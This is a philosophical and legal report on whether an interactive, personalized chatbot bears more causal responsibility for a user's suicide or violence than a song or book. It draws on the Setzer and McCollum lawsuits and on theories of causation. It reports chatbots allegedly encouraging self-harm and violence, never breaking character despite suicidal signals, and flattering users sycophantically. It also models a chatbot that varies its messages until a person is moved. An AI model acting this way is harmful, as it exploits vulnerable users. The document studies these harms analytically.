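# Does an Interactive, Personalized AI Bear More Causal Responsibility for Harm than a Book or Song?

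## What is being compared and what the question asks

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with its user in ordinary language. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) recounts how some users died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot, and how at least one man set out to kill someone else with a chatbot's encouragement. Relatives of the dead hold the companies that make the chatbots responsible, while others call this a moral panic. People blamed novels and songs for deaths long before chatbots existed, and the dispute is partly about whether a chatbot differs from them in any way that matters.

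John McCollum, 19, died by suicide in October 1984 after repeatedly playing albums by the rock singer Ozzy Osbourne, reportedly over five hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Alleges 'Hidden' Osbourne Suicide Lyrics*. He had a drinking problem and serious emotional problems. His family sued Osbourne and the label CBS Records, and lost on appeal in 1988.

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14, ten months after he began using Character.AI, an app where people chat with software that plays fictional characters and celebrities. His mother's lawsuit alleged that he had become addicted to the app and felt he had fallen in love with a character modeled on one from *Game of Thrones*. KPRC AM 950's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) reported that the company reached a mediated settlement with the family before it filed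 for bankruptcy in October 2026.

Neither lawsuit produced a finding about what caused the death. In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), the California Court of Appeal assumed the family's allegations were true and held that they still would not support a claim. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida also assumed the allegations were true, because the case was at an early stage, and the parties settled before trial. Much of what people say about either death therefore rests on one side's account.

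Defendants themselves compare the two kinds of case. CBS's lawyers argued that Osbourne was no more responsible for his fans' responses than Shakespeare would be for an audience's reaction to Hamlet's soliloquy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Suit's End Upheld*. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, argued that the US constitution's guarantee of free speech barred the Setzer suit just as it had barred similar claims against other media for decades, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a summary by the free-speech organization FIRE. That argument depends on the chatbot being a medium like the others.

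### Fixed works, games and chatbots

In this report, a static medium is a work, such as a book, song or film, whose content is the same for everyone and does not change after release. A chatbot is a conversational AI system that writes each reply in response to what the particular user has said. The systems in dispute run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. They compose each sentence at the moment of use, so nobody at the company has written or read it beforehand.

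Video games fall in between, and Voinea and colleagues call them "semi-dynamic". Some parts of a game are fixed, such as its scripted storylines, and others depend on what the player does. Robson and Meskin (2016), in *Videogames as Self-Involving Interactive Fictions*, give the example of a player of *Dark Souls 2* who decides whether to fight an optional opponent and which of two factions to join. Her decisions determine what happens in that playthrough, but only within limits set by the developers. A chatbot's maker can also set limits by blocking some topics, but the conversation can otherwise go to almost any subject, including the user's own life.

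Robson and Meskin consider a novel that addresses the reader as "you" interactive only in a fairly trivial sense, because the reader has virtually no influence over the text. They prefer a test from the philosopher Dominic Lopes, on which a work is interactive if the user's actions partly determine its structure. McCollum's family relied on the trivial sense when they alleged that Osbourne often sang directly to "you", so that a listener could feel he was talking to him personally. They also alleged that the music was aimed at troubled adolescents and young adults. Both things could add to a song's power, but neither makes it a reply to the listener, since every buyer of the album heard the same words.

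People who call chatbots "interactive and personalized" usually have three properties in mind at once, and these can come apart.

Responsiveness is how much the content changes with what a particular listener says or does. If a user writes something despairing, the chatbot builds its next reply partly from that despair, and the user then answers that reply. Unlike a record, a chatbot can follow someone into a dark line of thought, but it can also change the subject or point to a helpline. This is why the Setzer family complained about what was missing from the conversations as well as what was in them. Nover reported in *Is AI responsible for a teen's suicide?* that, according to the lawsuit, the boy gave numerous indications that he was suicidal and the chatbot never broke character.

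Personalization is the shaping of output with stored or inferred information about the user, such as a memory of past conversations. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, stressed this in her testimony to the US Senate, describing memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). Voinea and colleagues make the milder point that recalling earlier conversations creates the impression of a continuing relationship, and that intimacy between people rests on shared history. A chatbot with its memory switched off still responds to everything within a conversation, but it starts the next one from nothing. By contrast, a music service that uses a listener's history to pick songs personalizes the selection but does not change the recordings.

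The third property is endless availability. Chapters and books finish, and Voinea and colleagues think these stopping points give readers a chance to reflect and to leave the mood of the story. A chatbot is available on a phone at any hour, in an interface that looks like the one people use to message friends. The contrast with static media is weaker than it first appears, because McCollum could restart his records as often as he liked, and apparently did. Some online games never close either. But a record has no new material after the last track, so much of the difference people attribute to availability may be responsiveness spread over many hours.

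Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, is often grouped with these traits, but conversation doesn't require it. A chatbot could reply, remember and be available all night while disagreeing with the user. If agreement turned out to cause the harm, the fault would lie in how companies train and design particular products, and a more argumentative chatbot might be safer than a gloomy novel.

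These distinctions affect how to read the evidence. An experiment that compares a half-hour conversation with a fixed text tests responsiveness. It has little bearing on ten months of intimate conversations that the chatbot remembered, as described in the Setzer complaint.

### Cause, contribution, blame and liability

"Responsible" is a slippery word. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of it, as *Hart on Responsibility* sets out: the responsibility that goes with a role, such as a ship's captain's; responsibility as a cause; liability; and the capacity to be held responsible at all. Arguments about chatbots slide between senses of this kind, and it helps to ask four questions separately:

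1. Were the words a cause of the harm?
2. If so, how much did they add to it, given everything else that was going on?
3. Is anyone morally to blame?
4. Is anyone legally liable, so that a court may punish them or make them pay?

Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), gives an example in which causation, blame and legal guilt differ. I am walking down your hall when a child runs into me and I knock over your valuable vase. My body broke it, so I am one of the causes, along with the child. But I had no control over what happened, and nobody should blame me. If there was no child and I was just careless, I am to blame, but I am still not guilty of criminal damage under the English statute Duff discusses, which requires intention or recklessness. Inferring blame from causation, or guilt from blame, therefore requires an extra premise.

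The usual legal test for the first question is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American law. It is hard to apply to a suicide, since nobody can rerun the night without the record or the phone. A single death can also have many but-for causes. An illness, a quarrel and an evening alone might each meet the test.

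For that reason, "he was already unwell" is a poor answer to the first question. Moore notes that courts commonly hold a defendant liable when the defendant's act was one of several necessary factors, and that a victim's unusual pre-existing vulnerability does not remove that liability. Prior illness bears instead on the second question, causal contribution, which means how much a cause added to an outcome that had several causes. Tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, sometimes divides damages by the strength of each causal connection. Philosophers disagree about what makes one causal connection stronger than another.

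The test also requires specifying what to imagine in place of the suspected cause. Would Setzer have lived if he had never used a chatbot, or if he had used the same chatbot with better safeguards? The answers could differ, because a harm might depend on the product's existence without depending on anything wrong with it. Moore notes that courts occasionally, though inconsistently, refuse liability when the harm did not depend on the culpable aspect of the defendant's conduct. The alternatives for a song are cruder, because it can only be kept off sale or sold with different words for everyone.

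Questions about cause also come at two levels. General causation concerns whether something can raise the rate of a harm in a population. Individual causation, which American courts tend to call "specific causation", concerns whether it produced a particular case. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a guide for judges, explain that epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, focuses on the general question. It can establish that smoking causes lung cancer without establishing that smoking caused a particular smoker's tumor. Similarly, research on the Werther effect, a rise in suicides after a suicide is prominently reported or portrayed, can show that more people died than expected, but not which deaths were the extra ones.

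For chatbots, the evidence is nearly the opposite, with long transcripts from individual cases and very few population figures. A transcript shows what the person read and wrote, hour by hour, but not what would have happened without the conversation. Such judgments are uncertain even for someone who knows the person. According to the Setzer complaint, for example, the boy's therapist did not know about the app and attributed his troubles to social media.

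Better population studies would help, but chatbots are hard to study this way. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) describes how epidemiologists look for a change in the rate of a disease after exposure to a substance, usually by observation, because deliberately exposing people to a suspected hazard would be unethical. A song is a reasonably well-defined exposure because everyone who hears it hears the same thing. Chatbot use ranges from asking a homework question to carrying on a months-long romance, and two people who spend equal time with the same product may read nothing in common. A study could therefore find no effect across all users even if the product seriously harmed a few.

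A person who dies by suicide has also done something. Lawyers use the term "intervening act" for a later free decision that is said to cut the link between an earlier act and the harm. Moore sets demanding conditions for this. Among other things, the later person must act voluntarily, must not take the motive from the earlier party, and must be a responsible agent, which rules out the very young, the insane and the very drunk. Both families' allegations cast doubt on whether these conditions were met. McCollum's family claimed that the music had created "an uncontrollable impulse" in him, which amounts to denying that he decided freely. Setzer was 14, and his mother's case was that the chatbot had shaped what he wanted.

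### Two readings of "the AI bears responsibility"

The question in Nover's headline, whether AI is responsible for a teenager's suicide, can be read in two ways. It could mean whether the chatbot's output helped cause the death, or whether the company that built and ran the chatbot should answer for what happened. In the first sense, a storm can be responsible for a shipwreck, though nobody would hold it accountable.

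The two readings often appear together. When the Florida judge allowed claims in the Setzer case to proceed, the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from lawyers on the family's side, described the core issue as whether the language model was a defective product that led to foreseeable harms which all four defendants had a legal duty to prevent. The defect and the harm belong to the first reading, and the duty belongs to the second. The defendants were two companies and two founders, and did not include the chatbot itself.

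Voinea and colleagues give a philosophical reason for not blaming the chatbot. On their view, a user who talks to a chatbot is playing make-believe, with the generated text as a prop, much as a novel's text is for its reader. The chatbot's character is therefore fictional and can no more deserve blame than Hamlet can. They say the company, however, can be morally responsible even if no one there intended the harm or could predict what the chatbot would write. The standard they apply is a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

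Holding a company to account in this way is not the same as blaming it. Duff distinguishes answerability from liability. If I drive into your parked car, you may demand an explanation, and my explanation may clear me, for instance because the steering failed despite careful maintenance. A chatbot company could likewise owe the public an explanation for a death, and that explanation could clear the company.

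A chatbot could be "more responsible" than a song on one reading and not on the other. A song might contribute heavily to a death that its writer could not have foreseen, while a chatbot might contribute only slightly to a death even though its maker had clear warnings in the conversation logs and left the product unchanged. A song is also easier to trace to a person than a chatbot's output is, because the songwriter chose the words. No employee of Character Technologies chose the sentences that Setzer read. The company can instead be asked to answer for how it designed the characters, whom it let use them, which safeguards it built, and what it changed once the app was running.

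## Philosophical accounts of causal contribution

A song and a conversation can each be among the causes of what someone does next. It is harder to say whether one can be more of a cause than the other, and whether a conversation would be because it responds to the person. Several philosophical accounts of causation bear on these questions, but their examples involve rocks, soldiers and polluted rivers, so applying them to songs and chatbots requires inventing some new ones.

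### Dependence and probability

The but-for test counts a song or a conversation as a cause of a death if the person would have lived without it. The test has no degrees, so it ignores responsiveness. It also fails when another cause would have produced the same outcome. David Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, describes Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so the test implies that she didn't break the bottle, though she plainly did. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, give a similar case in which three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when any two could have managed it. The rescue would have happened if any one of them had been absent, so the test implies that none of them caused it.

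A person in despair often has other things to turn to. Someone who hadn't played one bleak album might have played another, and a user whose chatbot went offline might have opened a rival app or brooded alone. But "he would have found something else" doesn't show that what he did find was not a cause. Lewis considers the extreme version of this defence, that nothing causes a death because everyone dies anyway. Without his execution, the outlaw Ned Kelly would still have died, but at another time and in another way. Lewis concludes that when and how something happens matter as well as whether it happens.

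In the earlier *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), Lewis extended his account to events that happen partly by chance. One event causes another if, just after the first, the chance of the second was much higher than it would otherwise have been. He measured "much higher" as a ratio, so raising a chance from 0.1% to 1% counts for as much as raising it from 10% to 100%. This measure suits rare harms. If a song raised a listener's risk of harm from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, it would be a cause if the harm happened, even though the harm was still unlikely.

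On this account, responsiveness matters only if it makes the ratio larger. A reply fitted to one person may well have more effect than a lyric written for everybody, but experiments would have to show this. Timing also complicates the comparison, because a song is a short event with a clear before and after, while a months-long conversation is hundreds of events. A message that would have had little effect in the first week may have a large one in the tenth because of the messages in between.

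An event can also cause an outcome without making it more likely. Lewis imagines someone who throws a switch that replaces a reliable system with an unreliable one, which then happens to work. Throwing the switch made the result less likely but still caused it. Similarly, a user might leave an online group that urges self-harm and start talking to a chatbot that encourages it only weakly. This lowers her risk, but if she then acts on what the chatbot wrote, its words helped cause the harm, because the group was no longer influencing her. Conversely, as Braham and van Hees note, something can raise the chance of an outcome and then play no part in it.

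Lewis also answered an objection about individual cases. If a death had an 88% chance with a certain conversation and a 3% chance without it, some philosophers would say that the conversation was only probably a cause, since this might be one of the rare cases in which the death would have happened anyway. Lewis replied that if the world is truly chancy, there may be no fact about whether the death would have happened anyway. On his view, the conversation was a cause, not just probably one. A court's question about what would definitely have happened without the conversation may therefore have no answer.

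### Influence

By 2000 Lewis had replaced simple dependence with what he called influence. A cause influences an effect if a range of slightly different versions of the cause would have led to correspondingly different versions of the effect. In his example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment to soldiers who obey the senior officer. The soldiers would have advanced on either order alone. On Lewis's account the major's order is the cause, because the soldiers would have retreated if he had shouted "Retreat!", whereas changing the sergeant's order would have made no difference.

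Influence comes in degrees, though Lewis calls them rough and multidimensional. They depend on how many versions of the cause make a difference, how far those versions are from what actually happened, and how much the effects differ. For a song, we can imagine the same listener on the same evening hearing a consoling last verse instead of a bleak one, or a faster tempo. If her evening would have gone differently with each change, the song had a lot of influence on her. The same exercise works for a chatbot's replies.

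Influence is how much the listener's response depends on the words, while responsiveness is how much the words depend on the listener. A highly responsive chatbot may have no influence on a user who barely reads its replies, and a record may have enormous influence on a fan even though its words cannot change in response to that fan.

A chatbot's responsiveness can add to a reply's influence indirectly, because changing one reply also changes what follows. The user would answer differently, the chatbot would respond to that answer, and an hour later they might be discussing another subject. Changing one line of a song leaves the next verse as it was. But responsiveness can also reduce the influence of each message. If a chatbot keeps steering toward the same end, changing its opening message would have little effect, because later messages would make up for it. The influence then comes from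 whatever set that direction, such as the chatbot's training or the company's instructions.

Lewis discusses an extreme case of such steering from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way and can read his brain. She would take control if he were about to do something else, but he does what she wants unprompted, so she never acts. Lewis holds that Jones's own brain state caused his behavior and that the neuroscientist was an idle backup. Yet Jones would have behaved the same way whatever his initial brain state, so that state has no direct influence on his behavior. Lewis still gets the right answer by tracing a two-step chain from the brain state to the behavior, in which each step shows influence. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, argues that a counterexample from the philosopher Ned Hall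 is more damaging because it lacks such a chain.

A chatbot could be in the same position as the neuroscientist. If it would have worn down a user's resistance, but the user never resisted, its ability to do so did not contribute to what he did. A transcript can help determine whether that ability played a part, since it shows whether the chatbot's replies changed after the user pushed back.

### Robustness and the three listeners

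In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, Woodward (2006) distinguishes whether an effect would have happened without its cause (the but-for test) from whether the cause would still have produced the effect in somewhat different circumstances. A cause is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would have stopped it from producing the effect, and insensitive, or robust, if they would not. Woodward argues that people treat very sensitive causes as odd or second-rate even when they pass the but-for test.

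Woodward's main illustration comes from Lewis, who imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation. The letter gets one person a job, which pushes others into different jobs, so that people meet and have children who would otherwise never have existed. Those descendants later die. Their deaths depend on the letter, but they would not have if someone's great-grandfather had left a bar a little earlier. Woodward reports that every audience laughed at the claim that the letter caused a death.

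Woodward thinks that when people judge how sensitive a cause is to changes in circumstances, they discount far-fetched changes and care more about removing something that was present than about adding something new. A thick steel barrier would have saved the bottle from Suzy's rock, but people don't call her throw a sensitive cause for that reason. But a listener's mood changes from day to day, so it is reasonable to ask whether a song or a chatbot would still have caused the harm if that mood had been different.

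Suppose that today only a message about loneliness would move Ann, only one about anger would move Ben, and only one about guilt would move Cleo. A song about loneliness moves only Ann. A chatbot that also starts with loneliness moves all three, because it can change its message when a reply is flat. It moves Ann on the first attempt, Ben after switching to anger, and Cleo on the third attempt.

If their moods change so that each person is equally likely to be open to any of the three messages tomorrow, there are 27 possible combinations. The chatbot moves all three people in every combination, while the song moves all three in only one, nobody in eight, and one person on average.

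The song and the chatbot gave Ann the same words today, with the same result, and each was a but-for cause. But the song would have worked in only one of her three possible moods, while the chatbot, which could respond to her mood, would have worked in all of them. The chatbot was therefore the more robust cause. Woodward connects robustness with control, because someone who wants a result but cannot know the circumstances in advance does better with a cause that works in many of them.

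The example overstates the advantage of responsiveness in one respect, because a fixed album with one song for each message would also have moved all three listeners. Variety can replace responsiveness only when there are few possibilities to cover. With 1,000 possible messages, going through a list would take about 500 attempts on average, while a conversation in which each answer ruled out half of the remaining options would take about ten. Real people's answers don't narrow the options so neatly, and an ill-judged message may end the conversation.

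To be a robust cause, the chatbot in the example must also keep aiming at the same result and change its words until that result occurs. A chatbot that responded to everyone but aimed at nothing in particular would not be a robust cause of anything. The result could also be a good one. If the chatbot aimed to get Ann, Ben and Cleo to phone a friend, it would protect them more robustly than a consoling song would.

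Compared with a rock hitting a bottle, even a persuasive chatbot is a sensitive cause. Woodward notes that people give special weight to whether a causal link would survive different human choices, and the words of both songs and chatbots harm people mostly through what those people go on to do. Whether such a decision breaks the causal chain altogether is a separate dispute.

A responsive system also has more opportunities to cause harm by omission. Woodward compares a doctor who has sole charge of a patient and fails to give a vital medicine with a person who fails to send $10 to a famine charity. Once the doctor did nothing, the patient would have died in a wide range of circumstances, because nobody else could step in. The link between the unsent $10 and any particular death is much more sensitive to circumstances. Leaving a helpline number off a record resembles failing to send the donation.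 A chatbot in which someone confides is closer to the doctor, especially if nobody else knows what the person has told it. But a parent or friend might still have noticed something, so the chatbot's omission is a more sensitive cause than the doctor's.

### Putting numbers on contribution

Some philosophers have tried to measure how much each cause contributed to a single outcome. Braham and van Hees first repair the but-for test by counting an event as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual events that together were enough for the outcome. Each of the three walkers was a necessary member of a pair that could have lifted the trunk, so all three helped to cause the rescue.

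For each event, they then count the sufficient sets that would no longer have been enough without it, and divide that count by the sum of the counts for all events. Someone who did several things gets the sum of the shares. In one of their examples, a firm dumps two liters of a toxin into a river, a second firm dumps half a liter, and one liter is enough to kill the fish. That makes five half-liter doses, any two of which suffice, so the first firm's share is 4/5 and the second's is 1/5.

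Braham and van Hees designed the measure for people's actions, but it extends easily to other events. Suppose a harm requires both an existing illness and one effective message. If a song carries the message, the song and the illness each get a share of 1/2. A chatbot whose third message is the effective one also gets 1/2, because the two failed messages were not necessary to any sufficient set. The measure counts only what happened, so the chatbot's ability to try again does not increase its share.

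The number of messages can matter, though. If the harm required the illness and four separate messages, the chatbot's share would be 4/5. An album of four necessary songs would get the same share. If four replies from the user were also necessary, the chatbot's share would drop to 4/9. But if any one of the chatbot's four messages would have been enough, given the illness, then the illness is critical to 15 sufficient sets and each message to only one, so the chatbot's share is 4/19, or about 21%. That is less than half the share of a single song that would have been enough given the illness. Extra robustness can therefore lower a cause's score, which is hard to accept in a measure of contribution.

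Other measures give robustness more weight. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) surveys them before rejecting the whole idea. One approach, which the paper associates with Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), compares the possible situations in which each candidate would have caused the effect, and can weigh some situations more heavily than others. *Graded causation and moral responsibility* (Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, 2024) points out that Halpern and Hitchcock's account ranks causes without giving each a number.

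According to Baron and colleagues, Kaiserman (2016) denies that one thing can be more of a cause than another, but accepts that it can contribute more to the effect. Similarly, when Alice and Bob surround a tree together, neither surrounds it more than the other, but one can contribute more to the surrounding. Kaiserman measures a factor's contribution by how close it came to being enough for the effect, while rival measures use how close it came to being necessary. In a forest fire, the oxygen was necessary but nowhere near enough, while the lightning came close to being enough but may not have been necessary if a careless smoker was nearby.

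The table below gives each measure's result for Ann, who is equally likely to be in any of the three moods. The row for Braham and van Hees assumes that she was in fact moved and that her illness was the only other cause.

| Measure | Song | Chatbot that tries again |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the actual outcome (Braham and van Hees) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Possible moods in which it works | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
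| Closeness to being enough | 1/3 | 1 |
| Closeness to being necessary, if nothing else would have moved her | 1 | 1 |

Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, thinks such tables rest on an illusion. She argues that if causal contributions came in degrees, there would be several equally good but conflicting ways to measure them, and no principled way to choose. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, a summary of the article, she gives the example of a dish made with black beans, though any beans would do, and cilantro, which nothing can replace. The beans come closer to being enough for the dish, while the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio thinks it makes no sense to ask which contributed more overall.

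Baron and colleagues agree and add that people can usually use some other quantity instead of degrees of causation. If one polluter is more to blame than another, that may be because it caused more liters of pollution, not because it was "more of a cause." This approach works well for a polluted river but badly for a single death, which doesn't divide into portions that a song or a chatbot could have caused.

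Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, defend degrees of causation on practical grounds, because scientists often face dozens of causes of one event and need to know which matter most. A measure can be useful for this without being the only correct one. They also reject the idea that people who rate something as a weak cause are just unsure whether it was a cause at all. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues (2022), some participants were completely confident that something was a weak cause. Other studies that Illari and colleagues review found that people's ratings of physical causes rise with robustness. Goh's reply to Sartorio, *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, uses the example of a man who drinks light beer and moonshine. It seems sensible to say that the moonshine was more a cause of his drunkenness.

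Sartorio's argument is strong against a single scale that ranks every pair of causes, but it has less force when the measures don't conflict. In the table, the chatbot ties with the song on two measures and scores higher on the other two, so one can call it the greater contributor without choosing among the measures. The measures do conflict in the case of the four redundant messages, and there it is better to report each measure than to invent a total. Baron and colleagues also accept that degrees make sense for general causation, as in the claim that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity. So even on their view, one could sensibly ask whether chatbots raise the rate of some harm more than songs do.

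Philosophers dispute how much degrees of causation matter for blame. Braham and van Hees say the causal shares they calculate do not settle responsibility on their own. In their example, a junior officer gives a criminal order while a senior officer, who could have stopped it, stays silent. Each has half the causal share, but the senior officer is more responsible. Illari and colleagues also deny that degrees of causation can determine degrees of moral responsibility. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs think they can, other things being equal, provided we measure how close each cause comes to being enough to produce the effect by itself. If it takes ten units of a chemical to kill the fish, and one company dumped nine and another dumped one, both companies were necessary, but the one that dumped nine seems more responsible.

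### The mirror objection and the feedback loop

The chatbot that moved Ann, Ben and Cleo had a target of its own, but the usual complaint about sycophancy is that a chatbot follows the user's lead. If it only reflects the user's state, its gloomy messages are effects of the user's gloom, and it seems odd to blame the messages for that gloom. On this objection, responsiveness makes a chatbot less of a cause than a song, because a song at least introduces something from outside the user.

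A simple model helps to show what is right in this. Let the user's first dark thought give a push of size 1. The chatbot reflects it, and the reflection pushes the user again with a fraction *g* of the original strength. That produces a further reflection of strength *g* × *g*, and so on. If *g* is less than 1, the total push is

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*).

At *g* = 0.5 the total is 2, and at *g* = 0.9 it is 10. For a song, *g* = 0 and the total stays at 1, because nothing the listener feels alters the recording. Replaying a sad song is a kind of loop, but the listener has to keep it going. The values 0.5 and 0.9 are illustrations, not measurements, and *g* would not stay constant for a real user, who would get bored, fall asleep or phone someone.

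Strong amplification takes time to build up. At *g* = 0.5, five pushes give 1.94 of the eventual 2, but at *g* = 0.9, even ten pushes give only about 6.5 of the eventual 10. A chatbot that reflects strongly may therefore have little effect in a short exchange but a large effect in a long one.

The fraction *g* has two parts: how strongly the user's state shapes the reply, and how strongly the reply affects the user. If the reply has no effect on the user, the second part is zero and so is *g*. The objection is then correct, and the transcript only records the user's decline. In every other case the chatbot's messages are both effects and causes. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Causation"* describes a public address system howling with feedback, in which the sound in the air and the signal in the wires cause each other bit by bit. The amplifier contributes to the howl even though the first sound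 came from the room.

Woodward discusses a case that further weakens the objection. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that mistreats redheaded children, who then do worse on intelligence tests. The causal chain starts with the children's genes, but it would be misleading to say that the genes caused the low scores, since the link would disappear if people treated the children differently. Researchers are more willing to credit genes when a musically gifted child seeks out lessons and improves. A sad listener who picks sad records is a little like the musical child, because he chooses his own surroundings. A user whose despair draws despairing replies from an AI is more like the redheaded children, because his state triggered the replies but the system's designers could have built it to respond differently.

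There is no obvious way to divide the effect between the user and the system. At *g* = 0.9, removing the user's first push reduces the total from 10 to 0, while removing the amplification reduces it from 10 to 1. These differences of 10 and 9 add up to 19, more than the total effect, because nine of the ten units needed both. Splitting those nine equally would give the user 5.5 and the system 4.5, but nothing in the model justifies an equal split. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs cite Kaiserman's term "pie fallacy" for the urge to make such shares add up, which treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. The fact that the user started the loop does not by itself reduce the system's contribution.

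Whether the chatbot is a but-for cause of harm depends on how badly off the user was at the start. Suppose harm follows once the total push reaches 5. A user who begins with a push of 1 reaches 5 only if *g* is at least 0.8, while one who begins with 3 needs a *g* of at least 0.4. Someone who begins with 5 needs no amplification, so the chatbot could at most change when or how the harm happened. The same product could be decisive for the first user and redundant for the third, even though their transcripts might look equally dark.

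A chatbot that mirrors its users is a much less robust cause of harm than one that steers them, because it amplifies despair only in users who are already in despair and would amplify a cheerful user's good mood. Responsiveness makes a harm more robust when the chatbot varies its words to reach the same result with everyone, but when the result varies with the user, it makes the harm depend more on the user and their state. Mirroring could still be dangerous, because it most affects people who were already at risk.

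The loop can also protect the user. If a reply counters the user's despair, *g* is negative. At *g* = −0.5, the total is about 0.67, so the conversation has removed a third of the original push. A song can also console someone, but it can't adjust to give more comfort when the listener feels worse. A chatbot with *g* = 0.9 would also make a hopeful first thought, such as an idea of whom to call, ten times stronger.

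## Whether the person's own decision breaks the causal chain

In the feedback model, a user's decision is one more event caused by earlier events. Many lawyers and some philosophers think instead that someone who freely decides to harm himself or another person starts a new causal chain, so responsibility for the harm does not extend to a song or chatbot that influenced the decision.

### Giving reasons and causing events

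The best-known version of this view comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They wanted to explain how people pick out "the cause" of something from the many things it depended on. After a fire, for example, people don't call the oxygen in the room the cause unless the room was meant to have none. John Gardner's version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation in the law describes their method as working back from the outcome and stopping at the first new and independent cause. If a police officer comes to investigate a burglary and steals the householder's wallet, the burglar probably won't be held responsible for that theft, even though the officer would not have been in the house without the burglary. The but-for connection remains, so "breaking the chain" means only that we stop at the officer when we assign responsibility.

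Under Hart and Honoré's test, a later human act breaks the causal chain if it was "free, deliberate and informed". As du Bois-Pedain recounts in *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, endorsed this principle in 2007. A man had prepared a dose of a drug for another resident of his hostel, who took it himself and died. The judges held that the resident had made his own decision, and they overturned the first man's manslaughter conviction. If that decision was free enough to break the chain, it is hard to see how a songwriter could cause what a listener decides to do.

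Hart and Honoré also thought that persuading someone differs in kind from causing a physical event. A match lights whenever the conditions are right, but a person who hears an argument weighs it against other reasons and may reject it. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Honoré adds that we sometimes can't be sure that a person would have decided differently without one particular reason, only that all the reasons together were enough for that person. He accepts that someone who coerces or deceives another person causes the resulting act, but people wouldn't naturally say this of someone who advises or encourages. Hart and Honoré applied the distinction strictly. In a passage that du Bois-Pedain quotes, they deny that a criminal who gives his victim a reason to kill himself, without compelling him, causes the death.

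They still thought persuaders could be responsible, under a separate category for inducing someone to act. In such cases, the second person must understand what the first has said or done, act at least partly because of it, and form the intention to act only afterwards. The first person must also intend the second to act, unless he merely gave advice.

Neither a song nor a chatbot fits this category well. Someone who writes a song about despair rarely wants a listener to die, and a company that sells a chatbot doesn't want a user to die. It is doubtful that the software intends anything. The timing requirement is easier to investigate for a chatbot, because a dated transcript may show whether the user described a plan before or after the chatbot encouraged it. A user who had already made up his mind was not induced in Hart and Honoré's sense, though the encouragement might still have kept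 him from changing it.

Honoré also wanted a limit of this kind because, without one, people would lose the sense that some successes and failures are distinctively their own. A student's exam result would belong equally to her parents, her teachers, her doctor and whoever paid her grant, since she might have failed without any of them. A novelist whose book prompted someone to leave a marriage would likewise share responsibility for the divorce, and few readers would want to give up their own part in such a decision. The limit also seems to match how people ordinarily think. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers uses psychology experiments to argue that people do select causes by looking for abnormal events and choices, as Hart and Honoré supposed.

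### Feinberg on causing voluntary actions

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that one person can cause another's voluntary act. If a man tells a colleague that her train leaves in five minutes, he causes her to run for it, and she still runs of her own free will. Feinberg asked how much of the explanation lies in the stimulus, which he compared to pulling a trigger, and how much lies in the person who reacts. If a commonplace remark is enough to set someone off, that person's own character explains most of the act, and the act is mainly theirs, but it also belongs to whoever provoked it if an enormous push was needed.

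Feinberg therefore replaced Hart and Honoré's test with one of degree. The more "expectable" a reaction is, whether voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal connection.

Du Bois-Pedain shows the difference with an English case. A woman deliberately inflicted catastrophic injuries on a former lover. He survived a long course of treatment, but when doctors ruled out any improvement he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful. The Belgian doctors found him of sound mind and his request well considered. Few decisions are more deliberate or better informed, yet du Bois-Pedain argues that this one was at least as much the attacker's as his, because only the ruin of his life had led him to it. The Court of Appeal allowed the murder charge to go to a jury, but the jury convicted the woman only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, so evidently not everyone accepts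 Feinberg's reasoning.

No single lyric or chatbot reply pushes a person that hard. Most people who read or hear a bleak sentence do nothing drastic, so if someone does, Feinberg's approach explains the act mostly by facts about that person. Months of conversation with a chatbot might push someone much harder than any single message, but the effect of listening to the same records for a year might also build up in this way.

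The two theories conflict when the listener is vulnerable. For Hart and Honoré, vulnerability can make a decision less free, and so less able to break the causal chain. On Feinberg's trigger comparison, a fragile person who reacts to a slight provocation is acting mainly from his own condition, which seems to relieve the speaker of responsibility. Du Bois-Pedain answers that an easy trigger does not excuse someone who knowingly exploits it. She also counts a reaction as "expectable" if general experience would lead anyone to expect it, or if the speaker expected it because of special information about this particular person. A chatbot's user may supply that information himself, whereas a songwriter has only general experience to go on.

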